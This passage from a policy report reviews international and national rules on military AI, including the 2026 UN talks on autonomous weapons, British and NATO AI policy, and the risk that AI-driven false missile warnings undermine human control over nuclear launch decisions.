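The UN talks have a narrower subject, lethal autonomous weapons. Government experts have been drafting rules for them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Their drafts from 2024 and 2025 included steps to reduce automation bias in operators, but described the weapons as systems that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention. The provision would therefore help a person who activates or supervises such a weapon, but not an officer who approves a program's recommendation. Experiments on automation bias, however, mostly study people in the officer's position.

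At the treaty's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, countries gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called it a missed opportunity.

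Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported that about 100 countries had supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new measure. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee for negotiating an instrument, but that vote didn't bind them, and no state has a new obligation for now. Even a binding agreement in 2028 might not cover advisory software if it kept the experts' definition.

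### Britain and NATO

Britain applies one policy to AI throughout its armed forces, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon, so it avoids the American problem of deciding whether Maven is a weapon. The Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive, *Dependable AI in Defence*, requires teams to assess a system's ethical risks and test it throughout its life, and each major part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for compliance. These rules don't prove that British crews trust their software more appropriately than American crews do.

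In the Ministry of Defence's public report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), those senior officers describe the policy and the progress made since 2024. Publishing it is useful, but the officers are reporting on their own work, whereas GAO is independent of the Pentagon.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which allies agreed on in 2021, also cover AI in general. They include traceability, reliability and human responsibility. It is up to each ally to apply them to its own forces.

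| Text | Does it cover advisory software? | Who checks? | Public evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only when it is part of a weapon system | Services, the Pentagon's testing office and senior officials | Very little |
| Pentagon AI principles and tenets | Yes | Services and agencies, with guidance from the AI office | GAO's survey of 10 projects |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Each state | No required reports |
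| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Probably not | Undecided | Not yet in force |
| British AI directive | Yes | Senior officers within the ministry | The ministry's own report |
| NATO principles | Yes | Mainly each ally | No required reports |

### Who launches and who warns

Commitments on AI and nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to use the weapons. The US defence act passed in December 2024 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action, but it set no test for warning software. A month earlier, President Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they provided no way to verify that control.

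In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. The United States and Russia voted against it. In its 2022 defence AI strategy, Britain promises to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. That promise still allows AI in early-warning systems.

A government could keep all these promises and still start a war because of a false warning. Suppose software wrongly reports 200 incoming missiles with 95% confidence, and officers with no time to check pass the report on. The president orders retaliation, and crews launch the missiles. People would have controlled every step of the launch while acting on a machine's mistake. People also controlled the weapons during the false alerts of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and they avoided disaster because they had grounds to doubt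 the warnings. A rule about who may launch doesn't ensure that people will have such grounds.

In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader promise of human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Those actions surely include assessing a missile warning. The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, included a similar line, but the version that states endorsed that November did not.

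A US framework from October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. The framework was guidance under the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 cancelled, so the ban appears to have lapsed, unless the classified annex or another policy has restored it.

Even the broader promise requires little, since an officer who reads a program's assessment for ten seconds and forwards it is arguably "involved". It doesn't limit how often the program may be wrong or entitle the officer to see the sensor data. After the 1980 alerts, the Strategic Air Command made a more useful rule that usually required its duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the sensor data, and an inspector could check whether he had done so.

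### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The United States has long sought to confirm a missile attack with both heat-detecting satellites and ground radars, a military practice called dual phenomenology. The two kinds of sensor rely on different physics, so their errors should be independent. The practice does not limit the president, and no public law forbids the president from acting on one sensor's warning.

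AI could weaken the practice of checking infrared data against radar data, even if everyone continued to follow it. If one program filters both sets of data, or merges them before an officer sees either, a single fault could produce two matching detections. The requirement for independence would therefore have to cover the software too, with a separate program for each sensor and officers able to see both sets of readings. Separate programs may still share a weakness if engineers train them on the same simulated attacks, which is likely because there are no real attacks to train them on.

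Waiting for the second sensor also takes time, because the radars detect a missile some minutes after the satellites do. A government that plans to launch its own missiles before the enemy's missiles land has a strong incentive to accept software's fast, confident assessment of the first sensor's data. A rule against treating such an assessment as confirmation would help most in that situation, but following it would use up some of the few minutes the president has to decide.

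The public can't tell how well the United States keeps the two chains separate today. Hart and Goldwater's counts of false alerts cover only 1979 and the first half of 1980, but they are still among the most detailed public records of how the system performs. Publishing similar counts every year would help Congress see whether new software had made false warnings more common. It might also show an opponent roughly how sensitive the sensors are, but the senators published their counts even during the Cold War.
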